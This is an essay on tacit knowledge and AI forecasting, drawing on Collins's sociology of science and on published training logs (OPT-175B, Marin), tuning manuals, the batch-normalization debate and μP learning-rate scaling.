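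In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge could be stated, but for some ordinary reason nobody does so. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body, as knowing how to ride a bicycle does. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, as a language does, and people acquire it by living in the group.

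In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with people who already have the knowledge, whichever kind it is. So neither a builder nor someone listening to the builder can easily tell which kind the builder's feel for models is based on.

Relational knowledge has five subtypes. The examples from AI in this table are not Collins's.

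| Subtype | Why nobody tells it | Possible example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The people who know it keep it secret | The mixture of texts in the training data |
| Logistically demanding | Writing it all down would cost too much | The quirks of thousands of processors |
| Ostensive | It is easier to point to than to describe | What an unhealthy loss curve looks like |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realize that the learner needs it | A setting that everyone on the team takes for granted |
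| Unrecognized | The expert doesn't know that it matters | A way of shuffling data that happens to prevent spikes |

### A laser that nobody built from papers

In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when other gas lasers needed much lower pressures. A year and a half later, Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. He twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device.

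Secrecy was part of the reason. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one from the Canadian laboratory said that an article never contained enough to let anyone else build the laser. But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. Another group was told to shape its electrodes according to a set of equations and got the impression that the shape had to be very precise, which it found impossible. Yet a second British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

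A scientist who helped develop an improved version of the laser told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Someone in that position can build a laser but has little basis for predicting how a very different one would behave. Unrecognized knowledge is even less useful for forecasting, because the person who has it cannot take it into account and will be surprised when a new design changes the detail that mattered.

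Collins says he chose a field in which tacit knowledge would be unusually visible. He also reports that one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the improved version, so people can rediscover what nobody tells them.

### Sapphire, silk and lard

For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals vibrated for far longer after a push than anyone elsewhere could make them vibrate. If a crystal vibrates $f$ times a second, and the vibration takes a time $\tau$ to shrink to 37 percent of its original size, the crystal's quality factor is

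$$Q = \pi f \tau$$

The Russians had measured values of up to $4 \times 10^8$. At 40,000 vibrations a second, the vibration would take about 53 minutes to shrink that far. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a value above about $5 \times 10^7$, which corresponds to less than seven minutes.

Whatever holds the crystal also absorbs energy, and the losses add:

$$\frac{1}{Q_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{Q_{\text{crystal}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{support}}}$$

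With a support that limits $Q$ to $5 \times 10^7$, the best Russian crystal would give a reading of $4.4 \times 10^7$, and a crystal half as good would give $4.0 \times 10^7$. An experimenter with a poor support can therefore hardly tell the two apart.

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a team in Glasgow finally repeated the measurement. In 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov spent a week with them. The team learned to hang the crystal from a short, fine silk thread instead of piano wire, and to grease the thread with lard or by running it behind an ear, which worked only for people whose skin produced the right grease. They also learned to be more patient. They had been inclined to believe a result once several runs agreed, but Chekhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. He came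 back in 1999, and after another week's work they measured a $Q$ of over $10^8$. A member of the team later repeated this at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow team believed the Russians long before it had any measurement of its own. Its leader told Collins that Chekhov would say a certain change would make things worse, and when they tried it, it did. These were in-regime forecasts about adjustments to the apparatus, and the team could check them within hours. Chekhov was wrong about a piece of sapphire, though the leader concluded that everything he said would turn out to be right. He had left the piece with the team and called it excellent without checking, and they spent three weeks failing to get a high reading from it. He then looked in his notebooks and found that it was not as good as he had said.

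An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, so contact with Moscow was not the only way to succeed. Pinch (2013) questions some of Collins's examples and what he concludes from them, and the *Nature* editorial *A little knowledge* (2014), which retells the sapphire story, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". Still, the two cases establish that capable scientists can read everything published about a method and fail for years, though not how often this happens.

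### Designing weapons without testing them

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the boldest claim of this kind in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that designing nuclear weapons depends so much on tacit knowledge that if people stopped doing it, the skill could die out with the last designers, and their successors would have to reinvent much of it.

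According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Wigner knew the relevant physics as well as almost anyone, but his forecast was wrong because he didn't know what building the device would involve. This supports listening to builders about how long something will take to build.

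An experiment at the Livermore laboratory in California in the 1960s is evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They did, but they never had to build the bomb, and the argument is partly about what people learn from building and testing.

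The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Its laboratories use simulations and smaller experiments instead, but the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that senior managers say confidence in the weapons ultimately depends on designers' judgment. Older designers developed that judgment by checking their predictions against test results. Their successors have never had a full test to learn from, and a builder who forecasts AI ten years ahead is in a similar position.

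### What AI laboratories keep to themselves

Much of what a leading AI laboratory knows is relational. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), even among sixteen notable open releases, none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reports that some projects do release their training data and code, including Ai2's OLMo, and that Nvidia releases a good amount of the data behind its Nemotron models, though not all. Such recipes can therefore be written down and published, and inside a company that withholds its recipe, the recipe is already stored in a file. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks secrets deserve more attention than Collins gives them, because they blur the line between tacit and explicit knowledge.

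Unpublished failures may help a forecaster more than unpublished recipes. Suppose a laboratory tries twenty changes to its training method, three work on large models, and it publishes those three. An outsider who reads the papers sees three successes in three attempts, while an insider knows that the rate was 15 percent and will forecast much better whether the next promising idea will work. Collins suggested in 2000 that experimenters should report how many attempts a result had taken and how many it still took. The K2-Horizon team came close to this when it published its 40 rollbacks, but I know of no leading closed laboratory that regularly does so.

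Companies have gone to court over knowledge that may have left with their employees. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI may not amend its complaint again. In July, OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees, days after Apple had sued it too (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026).

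Apple later alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, as Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports. But Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* describes a dispute about consumer hardware, so it offers little evidence about training models. The xAI ruling shows only that xAI could not make a plausible case that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information, so knowledge may still have moved between the companies. American law protects specific secrets but not an employee's general skill, so engineers may take most of what they have learned to a new employer without giving anyone grounds to sue.

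Relational knowledge can support a forecast directly because it includes ordinary facts. A builder who knows that a certain method stopped helping above a certain size has a reason to expect less from it, though this advantage comes from access to information rather than from skill.

### How quickly other developers catch up

If the leading laboratories depended on knowledge that outsiders couldn't get, other developers would take a long time to match them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each release, Raschka calculated the time since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of capabilities.

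| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Other measurements give longer lags, and the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, open developers closed the gap with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only with Llama 3.1 405B, released more than a year later. Raschka's index puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind.

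By any of these measures, the knowledge that the leaders had not shared delayed others by months, compared with 20 years in the sapphire case. One explanation is that the knowledge spreads through papers and people who change jobs. Another is that competent teams rediscover it, helped by knowing that success is possible. A physicist told Collins that nobody would have the patience to get a helium-neon laser started without knowing that it could work, and that "once you know it will go you can do it."

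Developers can also catch up without learning how the leader did it. They can train their own model on a closed model's answers (distillation), which transfers some of the closed model's abilities but none of its makers' skill. They may also choose training data that resembles well-known public tests, which would help explain why the gap is wider on private tests. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real lag may be longer.

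The shortest lags are hard to explain by copying alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared 64 days after the closed model it matched, and a large pretraining run takes months, so its developers had probably done most of the work before the closed model came out. This suggests that they rediscovered the methods or that the knowledge had already spread, though they could have used the closed model's answers in the last stages of training.

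If others usually match a laboratory's methods within a year, its secrets should help its staff forecast the next few months much more than the next decade. That could change. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback that other developers would find hard to get.

### Reading a loss curve

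Training a language model involves nothing like greasing a thread behind one's ear. The most likely candidate for somatic knowledge is an engineer's ability to read a loss curve, which resembles a radiologist's ability to read an X-ray. But the curve plots recorded numbers, so if an engineer can see trouble coming, those numbers must differ from a healthy run's, and someone could in principle identify and describe the difference. In the K2-Horizon run, the most obvious sign appeared only in the last ten steps before a spike. Experienced engineers may see some other sign, or they may not see spikes coming any earlier than that. Nobody appears to have tested this by showing them curves cut off before a spike.

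I would therefore count most of this skill as relational, either ostensive or unrecognized. Collins thinks people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit too, and gives the example of cycling on the Moon. Gravity there is a sixth as strong, so a bicycle would take about two and a half times as long to topple, and a rider might have time to follow Polanyi's rule.

Knowledge that really is somatic guides action but adds little to a forecast. It may help basketball players predict the outcome of a free throw, but a cyclist's sense of balance doesn't help predict what bicycles will be like in ten years.

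### Knowledge that belongs to a team

Collins illustrates collective knowledge with a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks they cannot judge how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on standards that people share. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins locates this knowledge in society and describes individuals as parasites on it.

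AI teams also need a shared sense of what is good enough, including how large an improvement must be before they adopt a change, which benchmarks to ignore, and how much unexplained trouble to tolerate in a run. Another team might have asked for more evidence than the K2-Horizon engineers did before halving the batch size. Some of these norms are easy to state. A newcomer could simply be told to ignore any single gain smaller than the variation between identical runs, as the best researchers in TasteVal did, but learning when to make an exception may take longer. No sociologist seems to have published a study of a leading AI laboratory as detailed as Collins's work on lasers and sapphire, so we can't say how much of what these teams know is collective.

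If much of a lab's tacit knowledge is collective, a builder who speaks in public may be relying on judgment that works only with colleagues around. At work, someone would point out that the result behind a forecast came from a benchmark the team no longer trusts, but a journalist probably wouldn't.

Shared norms also make colleagues' forecasts less independent. If the errors of $n$ forecasters have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the average of their forecasts is only as accurate as that of

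$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters of the same quality. With a correlation of 0.6, ten colleagues are worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. When ten employees of one laboratory agree about the future, we should not treat them as ten witnesses.

Language models pose a difficulty for Collins's account. In 2000 he wrote that people can pass on abilities such as speaking a language only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Engineers have since produced fluent models by training them to predict text. Much of what a group knows must therefore leave traces in what its members write, and an outsider who reads enough of their writing might learn more than Collins expected.

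### Fluency without practice

Collins has spent decades among physicists, though he isn't one himself. In the mid-1990s, he joined scientists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and he gradually learned to discuss their work much as they did, without carrying out their experiments. In 2002, he and Robert Evans called this ability interactional expertise. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) traces the idea back to that fieldwork. When presenting one recorded conversation, Collins stops before his own next question and invites readers to work out what he should ask. He had asked which configuration an interferometer had been running in. Knowing what to ask is a form of judgment, which he had acquired by talking with physicists.

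Collins then tested his fluency in an experiment that *Nature* reported in 2006. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the physicist's field. Nine researchers in that field read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist's. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins's.

Nine judges are too few to show that specialists can almost never tell the sociologist from the physicist. If each judge had a probability $p$ of identifying the physicist, the chance that none would is $(1-p)^9$, which is about 5 percent when $p$ is 0.28. The judges also read only one set of answers from one unusually well-prepared sociologist. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that only people who do the work can understand it.

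If someone can understand a field this well without practicing in it, a good forecaster of AI doesn't need to have trained a model. The forecaster could still ask builders sensible questions and recognize a weak answer. The go-betweens in the laser study failed, but they were trying to help people build something, while a forecaster only needs to judge what others will be able to build.

However, the judges tested whether Collins could talk about what physicists already knew, and didn't ask him to predict anything. A fluent outsider may absorb a field's shared mistakes along with its vocabulary. And if specialists reading carefully couldn't tell an experimenter from a sociologist, a journalist is unlikely to learn from an interview how much of a speaker's forecast comes from experience training models.

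This kind of fluency also takes years to acquire, and it requires people who are willing to talk. Collins had spent about a decade with the physicists before the test. An outsider who wanted to do the same at a closed AI laboratory would first need access, and would probably have to promise not to publish some of what they learned.

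## What training logs and manuals show that engineers know

Collins had to visit laboratories to find out what physicists left out of their papers. Some AI developers have published their working notes, so anyone can read what their engineers did when a training run went wrong and what reasons they gave.

### Two months with OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 processors at the end of 2021. Its on-call engineers kept a 114-page log, which Meta later released so that other researchers could build on the work, as Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains. *OPT-175B*, a web page of notes on the model, estimates that training was under way for only 52 to 59 percent of the two-month run.

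Broken hardware caused many of the interruptions. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. The engineers had a procedure for these failures, which was to pause the run, test the machines, remove the faulty ones and resume from the last checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues had less evidence to guide them when the loss diverged. The model was trained in a 16-bit format that rounds a gradient of 0.00000001 to zero. To preserve such small numbers, the training program multiplied the loss by a scale factor, which it reduced whenever the results became too large for the format. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to fall to zero and the signals in the model's final layer tended to grow sharply. They therefore lowered the learning rate and restarted from a checkpoint where the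 factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals would shrink. This let training continue, but they report only a correlation. An engineer also couldn't tell from the checkpoint alone whether the signals would shrink afterward.

Meta's planned peak learning rate was 0.00012, twice the rate OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a model of the same size. Meta's engineers cut it to 0.00006 and eventually to 0.00003, raising it once in between. They had used 0.00008 for their own model with 66 billion parameters. The inverse-square-root rule that the K2-Horizon engineers found years later would have given about 0.00005 for the larger model. Knowing that general rule might have spared Meta's team some trial and error.

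In another episode, the engineers tried to replace the optimizer, Adam, with a simpler method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam's update is roughly

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is normally a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 100, it swamps $\sqrt{v}$, and multiplying the learning rate by 100 cancels it out. Switching off the averaging in $m$ then leaves plain SGD. The engineers made the first two changes, but found afterward that the averaging had stayed on, so the results were worthless. They then tried real SGD, but a bug disabled one of its settings and the learning rate was probably too low.

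The published paper reduces all this to a remark that SGD soon stopped making progress and the team went back to Adam. A reader might conclude that SGD doesn't work at this scale, although the team never tested it fairly. Susan Zhang, who worked on the model, warned in the abstract of a talk that the experiments would look "rather haphazard" because the team lacked the computing time to test every choice (Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*).

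### A recipe that worked on a smaller model

In 2025 Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, trained a 32-billion-parameter model, largely reusing the recipe that had worked for its 8-billion-parameter model. The loss spiked much more often than before, though it recovered quickly each time. Of the other practitioners following the run, some said it was doomed, some hedged, and some thought the spikes looked acceptable. They disagreed even though they were forecasting a single run a few weeks ahead and could see its loss curve. Marin doesn't report how experienced each of them was, so we can't tell whether the more skilled people forecast better.

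According to Marin's working notes on the spikes, the engineers were optimistic because the model was learning much more per unit of computation than their earlier ones. They limited the size of the gradients, then the size of the updates, and then skipped suspicious steps. These measures softened the spikes but didn't stop them, and by step 80,000 they had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer's records stopped them for only a few thousand steps, and switching to a newer optimizer, Muon, also failed.

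What worked was a change to the network called QK-Norm. A transformer decides how much attention one token should pay to another by multiplying two lists of $d$ numbers, a query $q$ and a key $k$:

$$s = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If the queries and keys grow during training, the scores can grow without limit, until each token attends almost entirely to one other token. QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a length of $\sqrt{d}$ before multiplying them. Apart from a learned multiplier, no score can then exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which was about 11.3 in this model. After the change the spikes disappeared, and the loss recovered from the disruption within about 10 billion tokens. The restart also raised the learning rate gradually from a low level, which might have helped, but the earlier restarts make it unlikely that this alone stopped the spikes.

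The engineers had considered QK-Norm at the outset but left it out, they explain, because of "some hubris from our 8B experience" and because a trial run with 70 billion parameters had also been stable without it. A Meta engineer had reportedly guessed that training becomes very unstable at around 70 billion, so size alone was a poor guide. Marin adds that the makers of Llama 3 seem to have trained much larger models without QK-Norm. Marin's engineers therefore know that QK-Norm stabilized this run, but not whether a model of this size needs it.

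The engineers came closer to finding the cause of a problem with the 8-billion-parameter model. Late in training, as they lowered the learning rate, the loss began to rise slowly. Resetting the optimizer didn't help, and neither did removing a setting that shrinks the parameters. Marin reports that the engineers then tracked the size of each part of the network and found that the output layer's weights were exploding. Adding a small penalty on large output scores, called z-loss, solved the problem, and they used it from the start of the larger model's final stage. But in later experiments that applied the penalty from the beginning of training, it made the output layer's weights larger. Although the engineers had found what was wrong, someone who generalized from how the penalty worked in the first case would have predicted the opposite result.

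Near the end of the larger run, the training loss suddenly shifted while the loss on held-back text stayed the same. The engineers reasoned that the data must have changed, not the model, and suspected their method of shuffling. It sent the item at position $x$ in the new order to position

$$p(x) = (ax+b) \bmod N$$

in a dataset of $N$ items. Every item comes up exactly once, but if $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 0, the first thousand draws all come from the first 3,000 items. A better shuffle removed the shift. This was knowledge of a cause, and it supports a prediction about any run that shuffles in the same way, whatever its size.

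During the same stage, the engineers accidentally trained the model on questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its score on the test was about 22 points below that of the weakest comparable model, which few people would have predicted. The leaked questions were in a different format from the test's, and the model had learned to assign a low probability to the test's format. When the engineers repeated the stage with clean data and the better shuffle, the score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

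The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models, the largest with 400 billion parameters, that completed training without any spikes. The team used Muon, the optimizer that had failed when Marin switched to it in the middle of a run. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show which of the team's many design choices prevented spikes.

### Two manuals

Manuals are meant to record what carries over from one project to the next. Google Research's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), a guide by five researchers to choosing hyperparameters, opens by deploring the "astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" in making neural networks work well. It adds that experts readily admit that some of what they do might not be well justified. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers the whole process of training a language model and draws on the company's experience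 with the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3.

Both manuals include recipes (what to do), conditional rules (what to do and when), and explanations. Here is one example of each kind from each manual.

| Kind of advice | Google Research | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Begin with a popular, well-established optimizer | Begin with a design that already works, and test each change on a small model |
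| Conditional rule | If you change the batch size, retune most other hyperparameters, above all the learning rate | Reject a change that hurts a small model, but test one that helps for longer before relying on it |
| Explanation | A larger batch saves time only while the processors have capacity to spare | Processors that start from the same random seed give parts of the model identical starting values |

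The explanation about batch size is simple arithmetic. A reader's summary of the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* gives it as

$$\text{time per step} = \frac{\text{batch size}}{\text{examples processed per second}}$$

If doubling the batch also doubles the number of examples processed per second, each step takes as long as before. Once the processors are fully busy, doubling the batch makes each step take twice as long.

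Hugging Face restarted the training of SmolLM3 after about a trillion tokens to correct a bug in its random seeds. The model had been doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage, and the engineers eventually found that processors sharing the work of a layer had all used the same seed. The predecessor fit on a single processor, so its training could never have revealed the bug.

Both explanations in the table are about how computers work rather than how models learn. An engineer can read the code to find out why two processors produced the same numbers, but the code doesn't show why one learning rate suits a model better than another. Six pieces of advice are too few to show that this pattern holds throughout the manuals, but it fits the logs, where the Marin engineers could explain their shuffle more fully than their spikes.

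The Google researchers wrote their advice mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and for similar problems such as predicting text. One of the Hugging Face authors told readers to expect the book to stay relevant for as long as the transformer does, which amounts to calling it a manual of normal design.

Hugging Face's rule about small tests could also lead engineers to reject a safeguard that their large model will need. QK-Norm, for example, might slightly worsen a small model that doesn't need it.

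Advice can also lose its conditions as people pass it on. The team that trained Marin's 8-billion-parameter model compared the Llama 3 tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with two others and found it did better on one measure. *Selected Experiment Reports*, the project's index, lists the conclusion as "Llama3 tokenizer is the best".

### Batch normalization

In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, two researchers at Google, introduced batch normalization, which made neural networks much faster to train. For each signal $x$ inside the network, it subtracts the average $\mu$ over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies two numbers that the network learns, $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

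$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Engineers widely adopted batch normalization, usually along with its inventors' explanation of why it worked. According to *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), the inventors, Ioffe and Szegedy, thought that each layer of a network has trouble learning because changes in the earlier layers keep changing the distribution of its inputs. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that batch normalization reduces it.

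In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. After each normalization they added random noise whose average and spread changed at every step, which made the inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. The network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and better than one without it, so stable inputs could not be the main reason for the improvement. They found that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so the gradient stays reliable over a longer step. Some other normalization methods smoothed the loss just as well.

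Their explanation is better supported than the original, but it hasn't settled the matter. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) derives the smoothing effect only for certain situations. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another account, in which batch normalization makes some deep networks behave like shallower ones early in training. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023), researchers were still trying to separate the effect of the normalization from that of $\gamma$ and $\beta$, eight years after engineers began to rely on both.

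The mistake did little harm to people who used the method. They even knew that it works better with batches of about 30 or more. This limit makes sense whichever explanation is right, because a batch of $m$ examples estimates the average with a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, which is 18 percent of $\sigma$ for 30 examples and 71 percent for two. But anyone who had used the accepted explanation to predict the result of Santurkar and colleagues' experiment would have been wrong, however many networks they had trained.

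### Alchemy or engineering

Five months before that experiment appeared, Ali Rahimi of Google had used batch normalization as an example of what was wrong with the field. In December 2017, he and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Synced (2017) reports that Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy", meaning that its methods often worked but nobody understood them well. He described an engineer whose model had an error rate below 25 percent until another team changed how the software rounded numbers, after which the model got almost everything wrong.

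Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that in the history of technology "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". People built steam engines, for example, before they had thermodynamics. He added that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade because the networks lacked theoretical guarantees, despite good evidence that they worked. He compared using only methods we understand to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

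LeCun's argument is a good defense of building things before one understands them, but it doesn't show that the builders can forecast. Makers of steam engines improved them for a century before Sadi Carnot's work of 1824 led to a formula for the greatest possible efficiency of an engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and releases it at $T_c$:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

With steam at 400 kelvins and surroundings at 300, an engine can turn at most 25 percent of the heat it takes in into work. An engine maker who didn't know the formula for this limit could still know exactly how to improve the next engine, but not how much more improvement was possible.

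Rahimi wasn't asking engineers to wait for theorems. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes his later proposals, which include removing the parts of a system one at a time to see which of them matter. Such tests can show that a component helps before anyone knows why. In a news report excerpted by MindBlog (2018), François Chollet, then also at Google, complained that people chose learning rates by "folklore and magic spells", without understanding why one method was better than another.

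Wide testing can partly make up for a missing explanation. The *2026 ICML Tutorial* (2026) quotes a defense of AdamW, a version of Adam, which argues that many groups have confirmed its advantage on many kinds of problem, and that explanations came later. Those results are good evidence about similar problems but weaker evidence about larger models, since the tutorial also cites a finding that the advantage of newer optimizers shrinks as models grow.

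### What engineers leave out

Published accounts of training are selective, as their authors admit. Hugging Face complains that reports "only show what worked", and Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, tells students that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. A log kept during the run is better evidence, because engineers write down their reasons before they know the outcome. But they record only the reasons they think are worth writing down. If an engineer glances at a curve and decides that nothing is wrong, the log probably won't mention it.

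Teams also have more reason to write up a run that produced a model than one they abandoned. The *2026 ICML Tutorial* mentions a major language model whose release was late because its developers spent too long on a new training method, but gives neither its name nor the exact year. OPT-175B, Marin's models and SmolLM3 all had serious trouble in training, but all were released. We therefore can't use such records to estimate how often skilled teams fail, or to check whether those that failed had followed the same advice.

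A team that publishes its prediction before training cannot adjust it afterward to fit the result. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that Marin announced an expected loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters, and that the finished model's loss was lower. This was a narrow test because the prediction was a single number.

### When software does the repairs

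Engineers have been handing over parts of this work to software for years. Meta's staff restarted the OPT-175B training run by hand at least 35 times. According to a talk on sam.onl (2026), the company's training run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, on about 16,000 processors, failed 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and automation handled 99 percent of the recoveries. Foreman (2026) planned a lecture at a supercomputing school, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, with about 30 minutes on starting a run and about 60 on keeping it running, including automatic restarts.

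Those programs follow rules that somebody wrote, but AI agents now also do work that needs judgment. In the TasteVal tests of 2026, an AI model ran the experiments that human experts chose, and the best model chose experiments more efficiently than the experts did. When people and agents divide the work like this, the person who can explain why an experiment is worth running may no longer be able to run it, and the phrase "the people who train the models" no longer covers everyone and everything with the skill.

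The use of agents to run training affects how much we can infer from a builder's record. An engineer who supervises agents may complete many more runs than Meta's team did, but see fewer of the failures that show where a method stops working. The skill also becomes easier to obtain, because a rival or an outside forecaster can pay to use the same agent, while a laboratory once had to hire the engineer.

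AI agents could leave better records than people do, because software can save every command they run and every result they get. Researchers could then count abandoned attempts as well as successful ones. They would still have to test the agents' explanations, as Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation for batch normalization, because an agent, like a person, can fix a problem and be wrong about why the fix worked.

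## Craft rules turned into general laws, and how far the laws held

Engineers have turned some of their working habits into formulas that anyone can apply. Such a formula is know-that, and it can support forecasts about future training runs. How far to trust it depends on the conditions under which people have tested it.

### A learning rate for every width

Engineers have long guessed the settings for a large model from those that worked on a small one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, call the results "hit-or-miss at best". They trained simple networks of different widths (the number of signals each layer passes to the next) to classify pictures. As the width rose from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate changed roughly tenfold. The rate that suited the narrowest network made the widest one perform very badly or diverge.

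A toy network shows why. It multiplies an input $x$ by $n$ weights $u_i$, multiplies each result by a further weight $v_i$, and adds everything up:

$$f(x) = x\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i u_i$$

Engineers usually start with $u_i$ about 1 in size, $v_i$ about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and random signs. Most of the terms cancel, so the output is of ordinary size at any width. The first training step then changes each $v_i$ by some amount $\theta u_i$, which changes the output by

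$$x\,\theta\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2 \approx \theta n x$$

Squares are never negative, so these terms don't cancel. If $\theta$ is 0.001 and $x$ is 1, the output moves by about 0.26 in a network of width 256 and by about 8.2 in one of width 8,192. A step that makes a small correction to the narrow network's output therefore moves the wide network's output far from its target.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, the maximal update parametrization (μP), sets the starting size and learning rate of each group of weights so that a training step changes the signals in every layer by about the same amount at any width. In the toy network, dividing the learning rate of $v_i$ by $n$ cancels the $n$ in the last formula. An engineer can then search for good settings on a narrow model and copy them to a wide one.

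Suppose the best learning rate for a transformer of width 256 is 0.004, and the engineer wants to train one of width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. With the Adam optimizer, μP gives these rates:

| Weights | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Input (the numbers that represent each token) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Hidden layers | 0.004 | 0.00025 |
| Output | 0.004 | 0.00025 |

No single learning rate would suit the whole network. At 0.004 the hidden layers would change too fast, and at 0.00025 the input weights would learn 16 times too slowly. That is why a very wide model with conventional scaling did worse than its μP counterpart even after Yang and colleagues had tuned its learning rate.

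The K2-Horizon engineers' rule, that the best learning rate falls as the inverse square root of the number of parameters, fits this theory for models that grow only in width. A hidden layer 16 times as wide has 256 times as many weights, and the square root of 256 is 16, so the rule and the theory both give one-sixteenth of the original rate. Most large models are also deeper than small ones, so the match could be partly luck.

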